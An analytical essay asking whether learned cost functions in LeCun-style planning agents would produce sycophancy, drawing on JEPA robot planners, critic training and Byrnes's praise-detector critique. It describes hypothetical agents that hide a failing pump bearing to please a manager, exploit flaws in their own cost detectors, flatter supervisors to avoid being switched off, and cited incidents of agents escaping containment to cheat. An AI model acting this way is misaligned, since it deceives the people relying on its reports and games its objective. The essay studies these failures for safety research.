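# Would learned cost functions make objective-driven AI agents sycophantic?

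## Agents that plan with a cost function, and what sycophancy is

An objective-driven agent is an AI system that chooses actions by searching. It has a world model, which is trained to predict the next state of the world from the present state and an action, and a cost, which is a number the agent tries to keep low. Before it acts, it uses the world model to predict the results of candidate actions, then picks the actions whose predicted results have the lowest cost. Control engineers have steered machines in roughly this way since the 1950s. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, wants to make this approach the basis of general AI, in place of the large language models behind today's chatbots.

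Sycophancy, a fault people know from those chatbots, means telling or showing people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. Chatbot developers train their models partly on human judgements of which answers are better, and a person can favour an answer for agreeing with them as easily as for being right. LeCun's design does not need such raters, but somebody has to supply its cost function. If part of that function comes from human ratings or from the company that runs the agent, the agent might be sycophantic too.

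### The architecture

LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, posted on OpenReview in June 2022, describes an agent with six modules. Perception estimates the present state of the world from sensor readings. The world model predicts which states will follow from a sequence of actions, and it may produce several plausible futures because the world is only partly predictable. The actor generates candidate action sequences and sends the chosen one to the motors or other outputs. The cost module gives any present or predicted state a single number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's "discomfort". A short-term memory stores states and their costs. The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

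Suppose a robot has to carry a tray of glasses across a café. One planning cycle runs like this:

1. Perception estimates the current state s[0]: where the robot, the tables and the customers are.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0] to a[T].
3. The world model predicts the state after the first action, takes that prediction as the starting point for the second action, and so on to the end of the plan: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
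4. The cost module scores each predicted state, and the agent adds up the scores: F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]).
5. The actor changes the plan to bring F down. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, which means the agent can calculate how a small change to each action would move the total, and can follow that slope downhill. Where the cost jumps about too much for this, he allows tree search and other methods. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the plan is good enough.
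6. The robot carries out only the first action, or the first few. Then it looks again and starts over.

After each action the memory takes in the states and their costs, for later training.

Planning this way is slow, and because the agent has only one world model, it can plan for only one complex task at a time. LeCun therefore adds a quick mode. A separate policy module learns to copy the actions that planning produced, and can then choose actions directly from the state without using the world model or the cost. The copied behaviour still reflects whatever the cost favoured during planning, including the cost's mistakes.

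### What goes into the cost

The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which the designer fixes and nobody trains afterwards. TC is the trainable cost, or critic. Each is a weighted sum of simpler terms:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

LeCun's examples of intrinsic cost terms for a robot include excessive force on the body, dangerous heat and low battery. He also includes drives such as curiosity and, in passing, enjoyment of human praise. He insists that the intrinsic cost be immutable so that the agent's behaviour doesn't collapse or drift.

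The configurator sets the weights u and v for each task, however, so the agent's behaviour can change even when the cost terms stay fixed. In an invented example, the café robot has an intrinsic term for knocks with weight 2, an intrinsic term for battery use with weight 1, and a critic term for distance from the customer's table with weight 3. Going straight through the crowd gives predicted totals of 4 for knocks, 1 for battery and 2 for distance, so the plan costs 8 + 1 + 6 = 15. Going round by the wall gives 0, 3 and 3, which costs 0 + 3 + 9 = 12, so the robot goes round. If the configurator raises the weight on distance from 3 to 8, the direct route costs 25 and the detour costs 27. The robot then pushes through the crowd, although none of the terms has changed and the intrinsic cost is still "immutable".

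The critic has two roles. One is to anticipate: it estimates how much intrinsic cost lies ahead, so that the agent need not run the world model all the way into the future every time. Its training data come from the memory, which holds past states and the intrinsic costs that followed them. Training takes a state at time τ and the intrinsic cost at a later time τ+δ, and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared difference between that later cost and the critic's prediction:

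loss = ‖IC(s at time τ+δ) − TC(s at time τ)‖²

If the robot was moving fast beside a table and took a hard knock two seconds later, training raises the critic's output for states like the earlier one. LeCun calls this the simple scenario and mentions richer ones in which the critic predicts a discounted sum of future costs, or a distribution of them. In all of these, the critic is trained only to predict the cost that the designer wrote.

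The critic also scores subgoals. The configurator can direct the agent towards one stage of a larger task, such as getting through the door before looking for the table, and a term in the critic then measures progress on that stage. LeCun's section on training the critic covers forecasting but gives no corresponding target for subgoals. Elsewhere he describes one way to learn such a term from people, known as inverse reinforcement learning. The agent watches an expert, infers what cost the expert seems to be keeping low, and adds it to the critic. His list of ways to shape an agent's behaviour doesn't include human ratings, but a rated cost, meaning a cost function learned from human ratings or comparisons, would fit into the same place in the formula.

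### What researchers have built so far

The working planners of late 2026 are much simpler than the 2022 design. Most of the robot work builds on a line of models that Meta's researchers call JEPA, for joint embedding predictive architecture. These models predict a compressed description of the next scene, made up of a long list of numbers called features, rather than its pixels.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) introduced a robot planner whose world model learned from about 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The videos carried no rewards, no task labels and no mark of success or failure. To give the arm a job, a person supplies a photograph of the finished state. The planner turns the photograph into features z_g, predicts the features ẑ that a sequence of actions would lead to, and takes as its cost the sum of the absolute differences:

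cost = ‖ẑ − z_g‖₁

The planner samples many sequences of moves at random, keeps the best few, samples again around those, and repeats. The arm then makes the first move of the chosen sequence, and the planner starts again. For picking up an object and putting it somewhere else, the experimenters supplied three photographs and had the planner use the first for four steps, the second for ten and the last for four. By setting this schedule by hand, they did part of the work that LeCun assigns to the configurator.

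For Meta's much larger latest version, *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models of up to 8 billion parameters on 23 sets of robot data from 12 kinds of robot. They kept the same kind of cost function, using one photograph of the final state and no intermediate ones. On a real arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping an object, 50% at lifting one and 27% at pick-and-place, and it took a few seconds to plan several steps ahead. In simulation, the models gained abilities in a regular order as training compute increased. They could first steer their own arm, then move while holding something, then get round a fixed obstacle, and only with the most training push an object towards a target. These models are only now learning to predict how a pushed object will move, and to flatter somebody by planning, an agent would have to predict how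 that person will react.

Both of these planners use a single-term cost that scores only the final predicted state, with no critic and no trained configurator. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) describes a planner of the same family that uses a learned cost on two of its four simulated tasks. Success ranged from 82% to 100% across the four. The learned cost estimates how far apart in time two states are, and it comes from the order of events in recorded experience, not from anyone's opinion of the result.

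LeCun left Meta to pursue the full programme at AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs, a company in Paris. It raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion in March 2026, in what Observer called the largest seed round in European history.

AMI Labs says on its website that it aims to build systems that predict the consequences of their actions and plan "subject to safety guardrails". LeCun expects such systems to be controllable because, he says, they can only accomplish the goals people give them, a remark that VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* repeats.

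The company is well funded and at an early stage. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said at the time of the funding round that it was starting with fundamental research and would not have a product quickly, as Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reported. In September its head of world models, Michael Rabbat, still described a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article. A paper and code for a hierarchy of JEPA models were released on 5 October, according to the October update of French Tech Journal's tracker on the company (2026). Each level predicts further ahead than the one below and passes subgoals down to it. With three levels, success at a simulated maze task rose from 18% to 73%. The forecasting firm FutureSearch counts this as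 an academic release, not a product, which seems right.

Nobody has yet trained a large agent of this kind on human ratings, so evidence on whether one would become sycophantic has to come from language models and from smaller agents that plan in simulation.

### Sycophancy, and how ratings become a score

An answer is sycophantic when it sacrifices something the person needs in order to please them. For example, a chatbot might praise a weak business plan because its author is plainly proud of it, or drop a correct answer when the user objects. Being polite is not sycophantic, and neither is agreeing with someone who is right. Actions can also be sycophantic, as when a cleaning robot shows its owner what the owner wants to see by cleaning the visible half of a room well and leaving the rest.

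Language models get much of their conversational style from preference tuning, which trains them to produce answers that people prefer or that a model of people's preferences scores highly. In the common version, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and use them to make the language model more likely to produce answers like those the raters picked and less likely to produce answers like those they rejected. Developers use pairs because raters usually find it easier to compare two answers than to score either out of ten.

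Between the raters and the language model there is often a reward model, a second network that learns to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score r. The usual way to connect scores to choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, raters are equally likely to choose either response. If A's score is higher by 1, they choose A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. The language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly, typically with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behavior. Some methods skip the separate network and apply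 the same formula directly to the language model.

This formula has no term for truth, which affects the scores only so far as raters notice it and care about it. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that are equally accurate and clear, and 60% of the time choose the one that agrees with their stated view. The best-fitting scores then give agreement a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. An accurate but unwelcome answer has to score that much higher on other qualities to tie with an agreeable one.

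Such a score can be used in LeCun's architecture by reversing its sign, because the agent minimizes cost instead of maximizing reward. A critic term could be TC(s) = −r(s), with r learned from people who compare predicted or recorded behaviour instead of written answers. Any bonus for agreement in r would then lower the cost.

### Telling a sycophantic cost from an honest one

The same test for sycophancy works for chatbots and planners. The tester holds the facts and the outcome fixed, changes only what the rater believes or is shown, and sees whether the score changes.

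Take a drone that inspects a roof, finds a crack and reports it. Keep the roof, the crack, the report and the eventual repair bill the same in both versions. In one, the owner who rates the report is sure that the roof is sound. In the other, she suspects a fault. If the same accurate report gets a worse score from the confident owner, the score is responding to her belief, and an agent that plans against it can do better by shading its reports. The test can also vary what she sees. The drone patches the crack badly, and the owner rates the work once from a photograph of the tidy side and once from photographs of the whole patch. In symbols, with x for the facts, y for the outcome and b and b′ for the two states of the rater's mind, the test measures

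D = C(x, y, b) − C(x, y, b′)

and asks how far D is from zero, and whether the lower cost goes to whatever suits the rater's belief.

The test should change what the person believes about the facts, not what the person wants. A cook who learns that a guest is vegetarian should change the menu, and a cost should change with that news too. The test also measures the cost, not the agent's behaviour. A biased cost may do little harm if the agent never finds the behaviour that exploits it, so a bad result indicates what the agent would gain by flattery, and the agent's conduct needs checking separately. A cost can also pass because it doesn't take people into account at all. The robot planners' photograph-matching cost passes perfectly because it doesn't depend on any rater's belief, but it also can't distinguish a helpful explanation from a useless one.

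It also matters whom the agent is pleasing. The user is the person it is dealing with now, the rater is a person whose judgements trained the cost, and the operator is the person or company that sets the agent's goals and rules. One person can be all three, as the owner of a household robot might be, but in a large commercial system they are usually strangers to each other. They also affect different parts of the architecture. A rater's leanings end up in the critic's parameters and remain there after training. A user is part of the world whose next state the agent predicts, so the agent can plan to flatter a user only if its world model can foresee the user's reaction and its cost is lower when the user is pleased. If raters rewarded agreement with themselves, the cost may well be lower when a user approves too, though that depends on how the learned score generalizes from raters to users.

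The operator directs the agent by setting its goal and the weights. The agent is meant to do what the operator asks, so operator-pleasing has to mean something narrower than obedience. Here it means serving the operator's opinion or image where this departs from the task the operator set. Suppose a manufacturer has an agent predict when a production line will fail, and the head of the factory has told the board that the line is good for another year. The agent is following instructions when it checks the line every week as the company told it to, but it is pleasing the operator if it moves its forecast from March to December to match what the board has heard. The operator will then have to deal with the consequences if the line fails in March.

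## The case that fixed objectives keep sycophancy out

In a February 2026 statement, reproduced in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, LeCun wrote that language models are unsafe "precisely because they don't have any objectives" and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He recommended systems that can only pursue the goals people give them, within safety guardrails. A guardrail is a cost term that penalizes some kind of harm regardless of the task. Such an agent would flatter people only if flattery served one of its goals, which its designers would choose.

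### What LeCun claims

LeCun was already presenting the idea at MIT in 2023, as a commenter noted in the forum thread *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*. In the slides of his Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he argues that AI systems should be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", and he gives the agent two kinds of objective. The task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, while the guardrail objectives are immutable terms that keep the agent safe. The planner applies the guardrails to every predicted step, at every level of detail. An agent planning a trip from New York to Paris would apply them when choosing an airport and again when working out how to get down to the street.

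In August 2025 Yann LeCun wrote on LinkedIn that designers should hardwire AI systems to act only in pursuit of the goals people set, within guardrails. He likened these hardwired objectives to animal instincts in the same post, which TechSpot quotes in *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he held the view in its headline in October.

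LeCun objects that fine-tuning never ends. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, he says that developers can train a language model on the common questions, but there is always a long tail of others on which it can suddenly look stupid. A planner can search for a good action even in a new situation. The same reasoning would apply to flattery. A developer might train a chatbot not to back down about arithmetic and then find that it still backs down about medicine, whereas a planner with a single cost function that doesn't reward flattery would not need separate training for each subject.

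The 2024 slides also use a formula to argue that language models can't be made reliable. If each word the model produces has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n words is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at one in a thousand, a thousand-word answer would be right only 37% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, but current models often correct their own mistakes. Even if those assumptions held, the formula wouldn't explain sycophancy, because random errors wouldn't consistently favor what the user wants to hear, as flattery does.

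When LeCun says that language models have no objectives, he means that a model produces its answer one word after another without searching for the answer that best meets a goal. He clearly accepts that training has a goal, because he describes in the conversation with Manyika how preference tuning trains models towards a score. He also allows that some newer systems do a primitive kind of search, in which the model writes many answers and a second network picks the one it rates highest. In his own design, the cost function applies to every decision, and a designer can read at least the hand-written part of it.

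### The disagreement with Bengio

LeCun's February statement was a reply to Yoshua Bengio, with whom he shared the 2018 Turing Award. Bengio also considers today's language models unsafe, but he wants to build AI without goals. In a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he compared such a system to the laws of physics, which don't favor one state of the world over another. He argued that a very good simulator of those laws would be trustworthy, and that an AI that only tries to understand its data could be too. Fortune (2026) reported him saying in January that systems that optimize for outcomes can develop hidden objectives and learn to mislead users. LeCun answered that no system can do anything useful without an objective.

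Bengio and LeCun are closer than that exchange suggests. Bengio's predictor is much like LeCun's world model without the cost module, and Bengio would let people use its predictions later to plan experiments or check on other AI agents. They disagree about whether people can safely give the predictor a goal.

One of Bengio's reasons for doubt, given in a note quoted in Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)*, is that staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any other goal, so a system may pursue them even though nobody asked it to. Keeping people happy could help in the same way. A warehouse robot whose cost function penalizes only late deliveries would benefit from reassuring a supervisor who might otherwise switch it off. Today's planners are far from being able to predict a supervisor's reaction, but leaving approval out of the cost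 function doesn't by itself rule out flattery.

LeCun's design copes better with another of Bengio's worries, that trainers often don't know what they are reinforcing because they reward one behaviour and strengthen another that came with it. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. A designer who writes the intrinsic cost as a formula can still get the formula wrong, but training can't add a preference to it.

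### From safety to sycophancy

LeCun makes these claims about safety in general. Applied to sycophancy, they give the following argument:

1. The designer writes the intrinsic cost, and no training changes it afterwards.
2. The critic learns by comparing its forecast with the intrinsic cost that actually followed.
3. No rater takes part in that loop. The agent's own records supply the right answers.
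4. When the critic is wrong, then, it is wrong about future cost. It may underrate a wet floor or overrate a narrow doorway, but nothing in its training pushes its mistakes towards what people like to hear.
5. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest total, so it gains nothing from a pleased listener as such.

Steps 3 and 4 are where the critic differs from a reward model. A reward model can learn to reward agreement because it is trained on raters' choices. The critic is trained instead to predict the intrinsic cost that follows. In the test that varies only what the owner believes, the facts and the outcome stay the same, so that cost does too, provided it has no term for the owner's opinion. The critic therefore has the same target in both versions, and any difference between its two scores is an ordinary forecasting error.

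Such errors can also be discovered. In the 2024 slides, LeCun recommends trial-and-error learning only when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome, to adjust the world model or the critic. If the critic underestimates the risk of the wet floor, the robot slips, which leaves a record of the error. By contrast, a rater who enjoyed a flattering answer may never find out that it was wrong.

The argument also holds whether chatbots' sycophancy comes from imitating human text, as LeCun believes, or from human ratings, as other researchers believe. An agent with only a fixed cost and a critic that forecasts that cost has neither in its objective.

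LeCun also claims that the agent *must* respect its guardrails "by construction", but whether it does depends partly on how they are implemented. If a guardrail is one term in a weighted sum, a large enough reduction in the other terms can outweigh it, as happened with the café robot that pushed through the crowd. In his February statement, he calls guardrails constraints, which is stricter: the planner would reject any plan that it predicts will break one, however low the plan's other costs are. Even then, the prediction may be wrong, so the agent could still break a guardrail.

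### How researchers train critics now

*Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner built at Meta that describes the world in sentences. Given a video of a kitchen and the goal of cooking eggs with tomatoes, it proposes several plans and writes out how each step would change the scene. A critic assigns each plan a cost, and the planner picks the one with the lowest cost.

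Most of the critic's training came from rankings that the researchers could produce automatically. They took part of a plan and added either the correct next steps or steps from an unrelated task. They also made copies with the steps shuffled. Training pushed the costs into this order:

C(correct steps added) < C(original) < C(unrelated steps added)

C(original) < C(shuffled)

For each pair, the main penalty is max(0, 1 + C_better − C_worse)², which is zero only when the worse plan's cost is at least 1 higher than the better plan's. If the better plan's cost is 0.5 and the worse plan's is 0.9, the penalty is 0.6², or 0.36, and training moves the two costs further apart.

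To test the critic, the researchers added irrelevant steps to the end of complete plans and checked whether the cost was lowest where the task was finished. The critic's cost was lowest there in 96.9% of cases, compared with 67.3% for the best text-matching model they tested and about 9% by chance. On plans from another collection, which listed actions without their effects, the critic scored 50.0% and the best comparison model 49.3%. So the critic measures progress very well on the kind of material it was trained on, but much less well on other material.

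In an evaluation after training, five people compared 550 pairs of plans from different systems. They preferred this planner's plans to those of a language model more than 40 times its size. Their judgements had no effect on the cost function.

Preferences did enter the training by another route, though. Chen and colleagues call their critic self-supervised, meaning that it learns without anyone labelling the data, but they also trained it on three existing sets of preference pairs: UltraFeedback, Orca DPO pairs and Math-Step-DPO. They treated the user's question as the goal, the preferred answer as a good action and the rejected answer as a bad one. GPT-4, which was itself tuned on preferences, judged the answers in UltraFeedback, so this isn't a clear case of human ratings. The pairs still depend on a judgement of which answer is better, with no later cost to check it against, and any lean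 towards agreeable answers could pass into the critic. The researchers' main ablation removed parts of the critic's input but left its training data unchanged, so it doesn't show how much the pairs mattered. They used preference data to help the critic generalize, and other developers will have the same reason to use it.

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a critic with no ratings or preference pairs at all. It estimates how many steps away a goal is, and it learns from recordings by temporal-difference learning, which means correcting each estimate with the help of a slightly later one. Training takes a state from a recording and picks a goal, often a state that the same recording reached later on. If the goal is one step away, the right answer is 1. If it is further off, the simplest version of the target is

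target = 1 + γ × V(next state, goal)

where V is the critic's current estimate and γ is a discount a little below 1. With γ at 0.98 and an estimate of 10 steps from the next state, the target for the present state is 10.8. Over many recordings, the short distances that are known exactly help to fix the longer ones. Training also penalizes overestimates more than underestimates, which moves the critic towards the quickest route in the data and away from the average one.

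This critic helped most where straight-line distance is misleading. In a simulation of two rooms joined by a doorway, a point just across the wall is nearby but takes a long detour to reach. With one world model, a standard planner reached distant goals 13% of the time when its cost was the distance between features, and 73% of the time when the critic supplied the cost. With a second world model, the critic made little difference (52% without it, 49% with it), and on a task with a two-jointed arm it made the same planner worse. Sommer and Schilling's own planner, which they trained to work with the critic, reached the distant goals 99% of the time with the first world model and 94% with the second.

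The planner's failures were physical. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, it chose plans in which the gripper missed the cube but the world model predicted that the cube would stick to the arm anyway. Sommer and Schilling ran the plans in the simulator and retrained the world model on the recorded results, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. On a scale where doing nothing scores zero, success rose from 83% to 89% with one world model and from 67% to 85% with the other.

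These results fit LeCun's view, and so does the learned cost in *Progress-JEPA*, which comes from the order of events. They are good evidence that a critic can be useful without ratings when the task is to move objects, but weak evidence about flattery, because Sommer and Schilling's simulations include no one the agent could flatter. The imagined grasps also show how readily a planner exploits an unintended error.

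### Where the premises hold

The argument works only if no intrinsic cost refers to human approval, and not all of LeCun's examples meet that condition. His 2022 paper mentions enjoyment of praise as a possible drive. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun's August 2025 LinkedIn post names subservience to humans and empathy as guardrails, along with simple rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a knife. An agent can check the knife rule from positions and speeds. For empathy, it has to estimate how somebody feels, and if it judges that by their smile, it can lower its cost by saying whatever makes them smile.

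The critic terms that score subgoals also have to work without ratings. In his 2024 slides, LeCun lists learning the cost module as an unsolved problem and suggests giving a low cost to behaviour that the system has observed. This avoids ratings but reintroduces imitation, which he blames for the faults of language models. A system that observed an adviser softening bad news would give that behaviour a low cost.

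Finally, people have to be able to state what they want as a cost. In industrial process control, they often can. The staff of a chemical plant can specify the temperature, purity and energy use they want, and sensors measure all three regardless of anyone's opinion. Observer reports that AMI Labs names process control among its intended uses, along with automation, robotics, wearable devices and health care. Much robot work is similar, since a cube is either on its mark or not. Health care is mixed. A meter can read blood sugar, but a doctor usually has to ask patients how much pain they are in.

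The hardest case is an assistant that gives advice, which LeCun wants to build. His 2024 slides describe assistants in smart glasses that answer all our questions and understand our preferences and interests. A photograph can't show whether someone was well advised about leaving a job. The results may take years to appear, and good advice can still turn out badly. A company can find out much sooner whether the user liked the answer, but a cost function based on that would depend on approval. LeCun's approach to dialogue adds another difficulty, because the system would plan its answer in abstract form and then use a language model to put it into words. The plan might be honest, but the wording would come from the kind of system he considers unsafe, and the less the plan specifies, the more room that system has to soften the message.

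## The case that human approval returns through the cost

Suppose an agent of LeCun's kind advises the manager of a chemical plant, who is sure that a certain pump is sound. The agent's vibration readings point to a failing bearing. It has two plans to choose from: plan A reports the fault, and plan B reassures the manager. Its world model predicts how he will rate the conversation as soon as it ends, on a scale from 0 to 1. He will resent the report and give it 0.4, but he will give the reassurance 0.8. (All the figures about this pump are invented.) If the cost is 1 minus the predicted rating, then

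C(A) = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6

C(B) = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2

and the agent tells the manager that his pump is fine.

The agent worked as designed. The world model predicted both ratings correctly, and the planner found the lower cost. The result didn't involve language-model training, so a designer can't prevent it by leaving out the imitation of human text that LeCun blames for chatbots' faults. The cost also does badly on the test that changes only the rater's beliefs. If the manager had already suspected the bearing, he might have rated the same report 0.9, for a cost of 0.1. The facts and the outcome would be the same, but the cost would differ by D = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

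The example favors reassurance because the rating is the whole cost. Most designers would add a term for damage to the plant. If reassuring the manager adds a predicted 0.5 for damage and reporting adds none, plan B costs 0.7 and the agent reports the fault. If the damage adds only 0.3, plan B costs 0.5 and the agent reassures him again. The agent will accept up to 0.4 of predicted damage, the gap between the two ratings, before it delivers unwelcome news. A rated term can therefore do harm without dominating the cost, so it matters whether LeCun's design would contain one.

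### How approval gets in

Approval could be part of the intrinsic cost, since LeCun's possible drives include enjoying praise. He also lists seeking people's company and finding their pain unpleasant, and elsewhere in the same paper he suggests a low cost when the agent perceives joy in people nearby. An agent that works among people needs some reason to notice them, and a liking for praise is an obvious one to try. It would often do good, since people tend to praise work that helps them.

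Making the cost term immutable doesn't make it safer, because training then can't remove a bias toward flattery. The configurator could still set the term's weight to zero if somebody noticed the problem.

A designer who wants a praise term also has to build a praise detector. Sensors can easily measure battery voltage, heat and force, but praise reaches a robot as sound and images. "Nice work" may be sincere or sarcastic, and nobody knows how to write a formula that reliably tells the two apart. The practical method is to train a network on examples that people have labelled, then freeze it. A frozen network meets LeCun's condition that the intrinsic cost must not learn, but its standard for praise still comes from human judgements.

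The people who label praise only have to say whether somebody is praising the robot, and they may get it right every time, whereas raters in preference tuning may mistake an agreeable answer for a better one. The agent would still have a reason to flatter, because its cost depends on praise. More careful labelling might make a chatbot more honest, but it would only make this agent's detector better at recognizing praise.

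The critic then learns from the detector. Suppose that the intrinsic cost includes 1 minus the manager's praise. After each conversation, the memory stores the state and the cost that followed, which is 0.6 if the agent contradicted him and 0.2 if it agreed. By reducing its squared error on these records, the critic learns to give contradiction a high cost before the planner has simulated his reaction.

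So the critic favours flattery because it predicts costs accurately, and more training improves its predictions. In LeCun's design, the memory can also store states that the agent only imagined while planning, along with their costs, so the critic could learn from imagined praise.

People could also shape a critic term directly. LeCun allows for a term inferred from an expert's behaviour, which would probably reward flattery less than one learned from ratings. A maintenance engineer who reports every failing bearing, whatever the manager thinks of it, gives evidence that a good adviser reports faults. But if she also tries to stay on good terms with the manager because she needs access to the plant, the inferred cost may include his good mood as a goal in itself, when for her it was only a means.

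Training the term on ratings would go beyond LeCun's paper, but not by much. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already outlined research on agents that learn a reward function from users' feedback, so that they act as their users intend. LeCun's own plans left room for this, since Meta AI's preview of his design, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), lists how precisely to train the critic among the details still to settle. A company that wants its assistant to give good advice and already has thousands of ratings could easily use them to train the critic.

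### A praise detector built from labels

In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Steven Byrnes worked out what a designer might do with LeCun's remarks on joy and praise. Byrnes works full time on how to give planning agents safe motives. He acknowledges that he had to guess at the intrinsic cost because LeCun supplies no code for it.

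In Byrnes's version, engineers record video from the robot's cameras during early tests, while it flails at random. They send the frames to paid online workers, who rate each one from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are joyful, whether the robot has human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. The engineers combine the ratings into a weighted average, in which pain lowers the score, and train a network to predict the score for any frame. They then freeze this network, which Byrnes calls the Prosociality Score Model, and add it to the intrinsic cost alongside the other terms.

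The table shows how it might score two moments at the plant, using invented marks and equal weights. The totals rank the frames in the same order as averages would.

| What the workers mark | Weight | Manager hears about the fault | Manager hears that all is well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction with people | +1 | 10 | 10 |
| Joy in people nearby | +1 | 2 | 7 |
| Human company | +1 | 10 | 10 |
| Praise for the robot | +1 | 1 | 8 |
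| Somebody in pain | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 22 | 34 |

The reassuring plan wins easily, and none of the five questions is about the pump.

In Byrnes's own, far more extreme example, an AI straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips until, delirious, they thank it for leaving the drip on. The score model might give that scene full marks for company, joy and praise, and the lowest mark for pain. Byrnes uses the scene to show how far a high score can be from anything the designers wanted. He doesn't predict that an agent would do this, and he notes that he isn't trying to get heroin himself, however good it might feel.

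Byrnes then raises two problems of generalization, meaning how a network behaves on material unlike its training examples. One concerns the score model. It is trained on footage of a flailing robot that people labelled, then frozen, but it has to score everything the agent will ever see. Byrnes imagines an AI that gets good scores from watching films of happy people, because the score model doesn't distinguish film from real life. The AI starts making its own films and finds that certain odd textures score far higher than any real face.

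The other problem is that the critic has to estimate the cost of future plans from a record of past costs. An agent that could invent new technology would consider plans unlike anything in that record, and the critic might badly underestimate the cost of some of them.

All trained networks make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, but those mistakes matter more when a planner uses the network. Researchers call an input adversarial when somebody has searched for it because it fools a network. In Byrnes's account, the agent does this search itself when it looks for the plan with the lowest cost. Suppose a detector wildly overrates one scene in 10,000. That would hardly matter to someone using it to sort a film archive. But if the mistakes fall at random, a planner that tries 10,000 plans and keeps the one with the best score will more likely than not choose one the detector has overrated. Byrnes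 sees some promise in penalizing unfamiliar plans, but he thinks the obvious ways of doing so would cripple the agent's ability to learn and do research.

Both problems involve networks that fail, but the agent at the plant flatters the manager even though its networks work correctly. Its detector correctly identifies his smile and its critic correctly predicts it, so solving both problems would not stop the flattery. If the networks fail, the agent may make strange films, which is bad but isn't flattery. For sycophancy, then, the most important part of Byrnes's reconstruction is the engineers' decision to score people's joy and praise, which comes before either problem.

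### Replies to Byrnes

One reader objected that Byrnes had the inputs wrong, and LeCun's paper supports this. The intrinsic cost takes an estimated or predicted state of the world as input, not raw video. That could help at the plant, because the state might include the bearing as well as the manager's face, and a cost could depend on the bearing alone.

Byrnes answered that the score model might then generalize better, but both of his problems would remain and labelling might get much harder. Anyone can look at a frame and say whether a person is smiling, but a list of learned features also reflects how the AI is thinking about the scene. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right label depends on which of the two the features represent. The features also change as the world model keeps learning, while the cost computed from them is supposed to stay fixed.

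Roman Leventov, another commenter, suggested training separate networks to translate the features into text. He would also slow the world model's learning so that the fixed cost, and the people living with the system, could keep up. He thought the model's high-level concepts might have to stay almost unchanged over any five-year period. That would be a serious drawback for a design whose main attraction is that it learns about the world.

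Peter McCluskey asked why the module should depend on labelled examples. He suggested training a network to predict the next frame of videos that show realistic body language, then using it to rate how a person would feel in a given situation. Byrnes replied that a network that only predicts frames can't be queried that way. A further comment offered one way around this, which is to train a simple classifier on the network's learned features, using a modest number of labelled videos. Byrnes accepted this as standard practice but said that the hard problem lay elsewhere. For sycophancy he is clearly right, because a detector that needs fewer labels still measures how people feel.

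A more promising suggestion was to base the cost on the agent's model of how people now, free from coercion and manipulation, would judge an outcome if they were properly informed about it. A manager who knew the state of the bearing might give the report 0.9 and the reassurance 0.1, so the costs would be 0.1 for reporting and 0.9 for reassuring. Byrnes agreed that this improves on rewarding the agent for joy in people nearby, but added that nobody, himself included, has proposed an intrinsic cost that gives strong reason to trust the resulting agent. The commenter granted that it might be hard to make an agent pursue this standard even if the agent understood it perfectly well. In practice, only the manager's actual rating is on record, so somebody has to supply the informed one or train a network to predict it.

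The same commenter also suggested checking each period for signs of approval and disapproval, and assigning a very high cost to even one disapproval. This would probably make an agent that gives advice more sycophantic. If a manager frowns at bad news, that counts as disapproval, so the agent would avoid giving him bad news.

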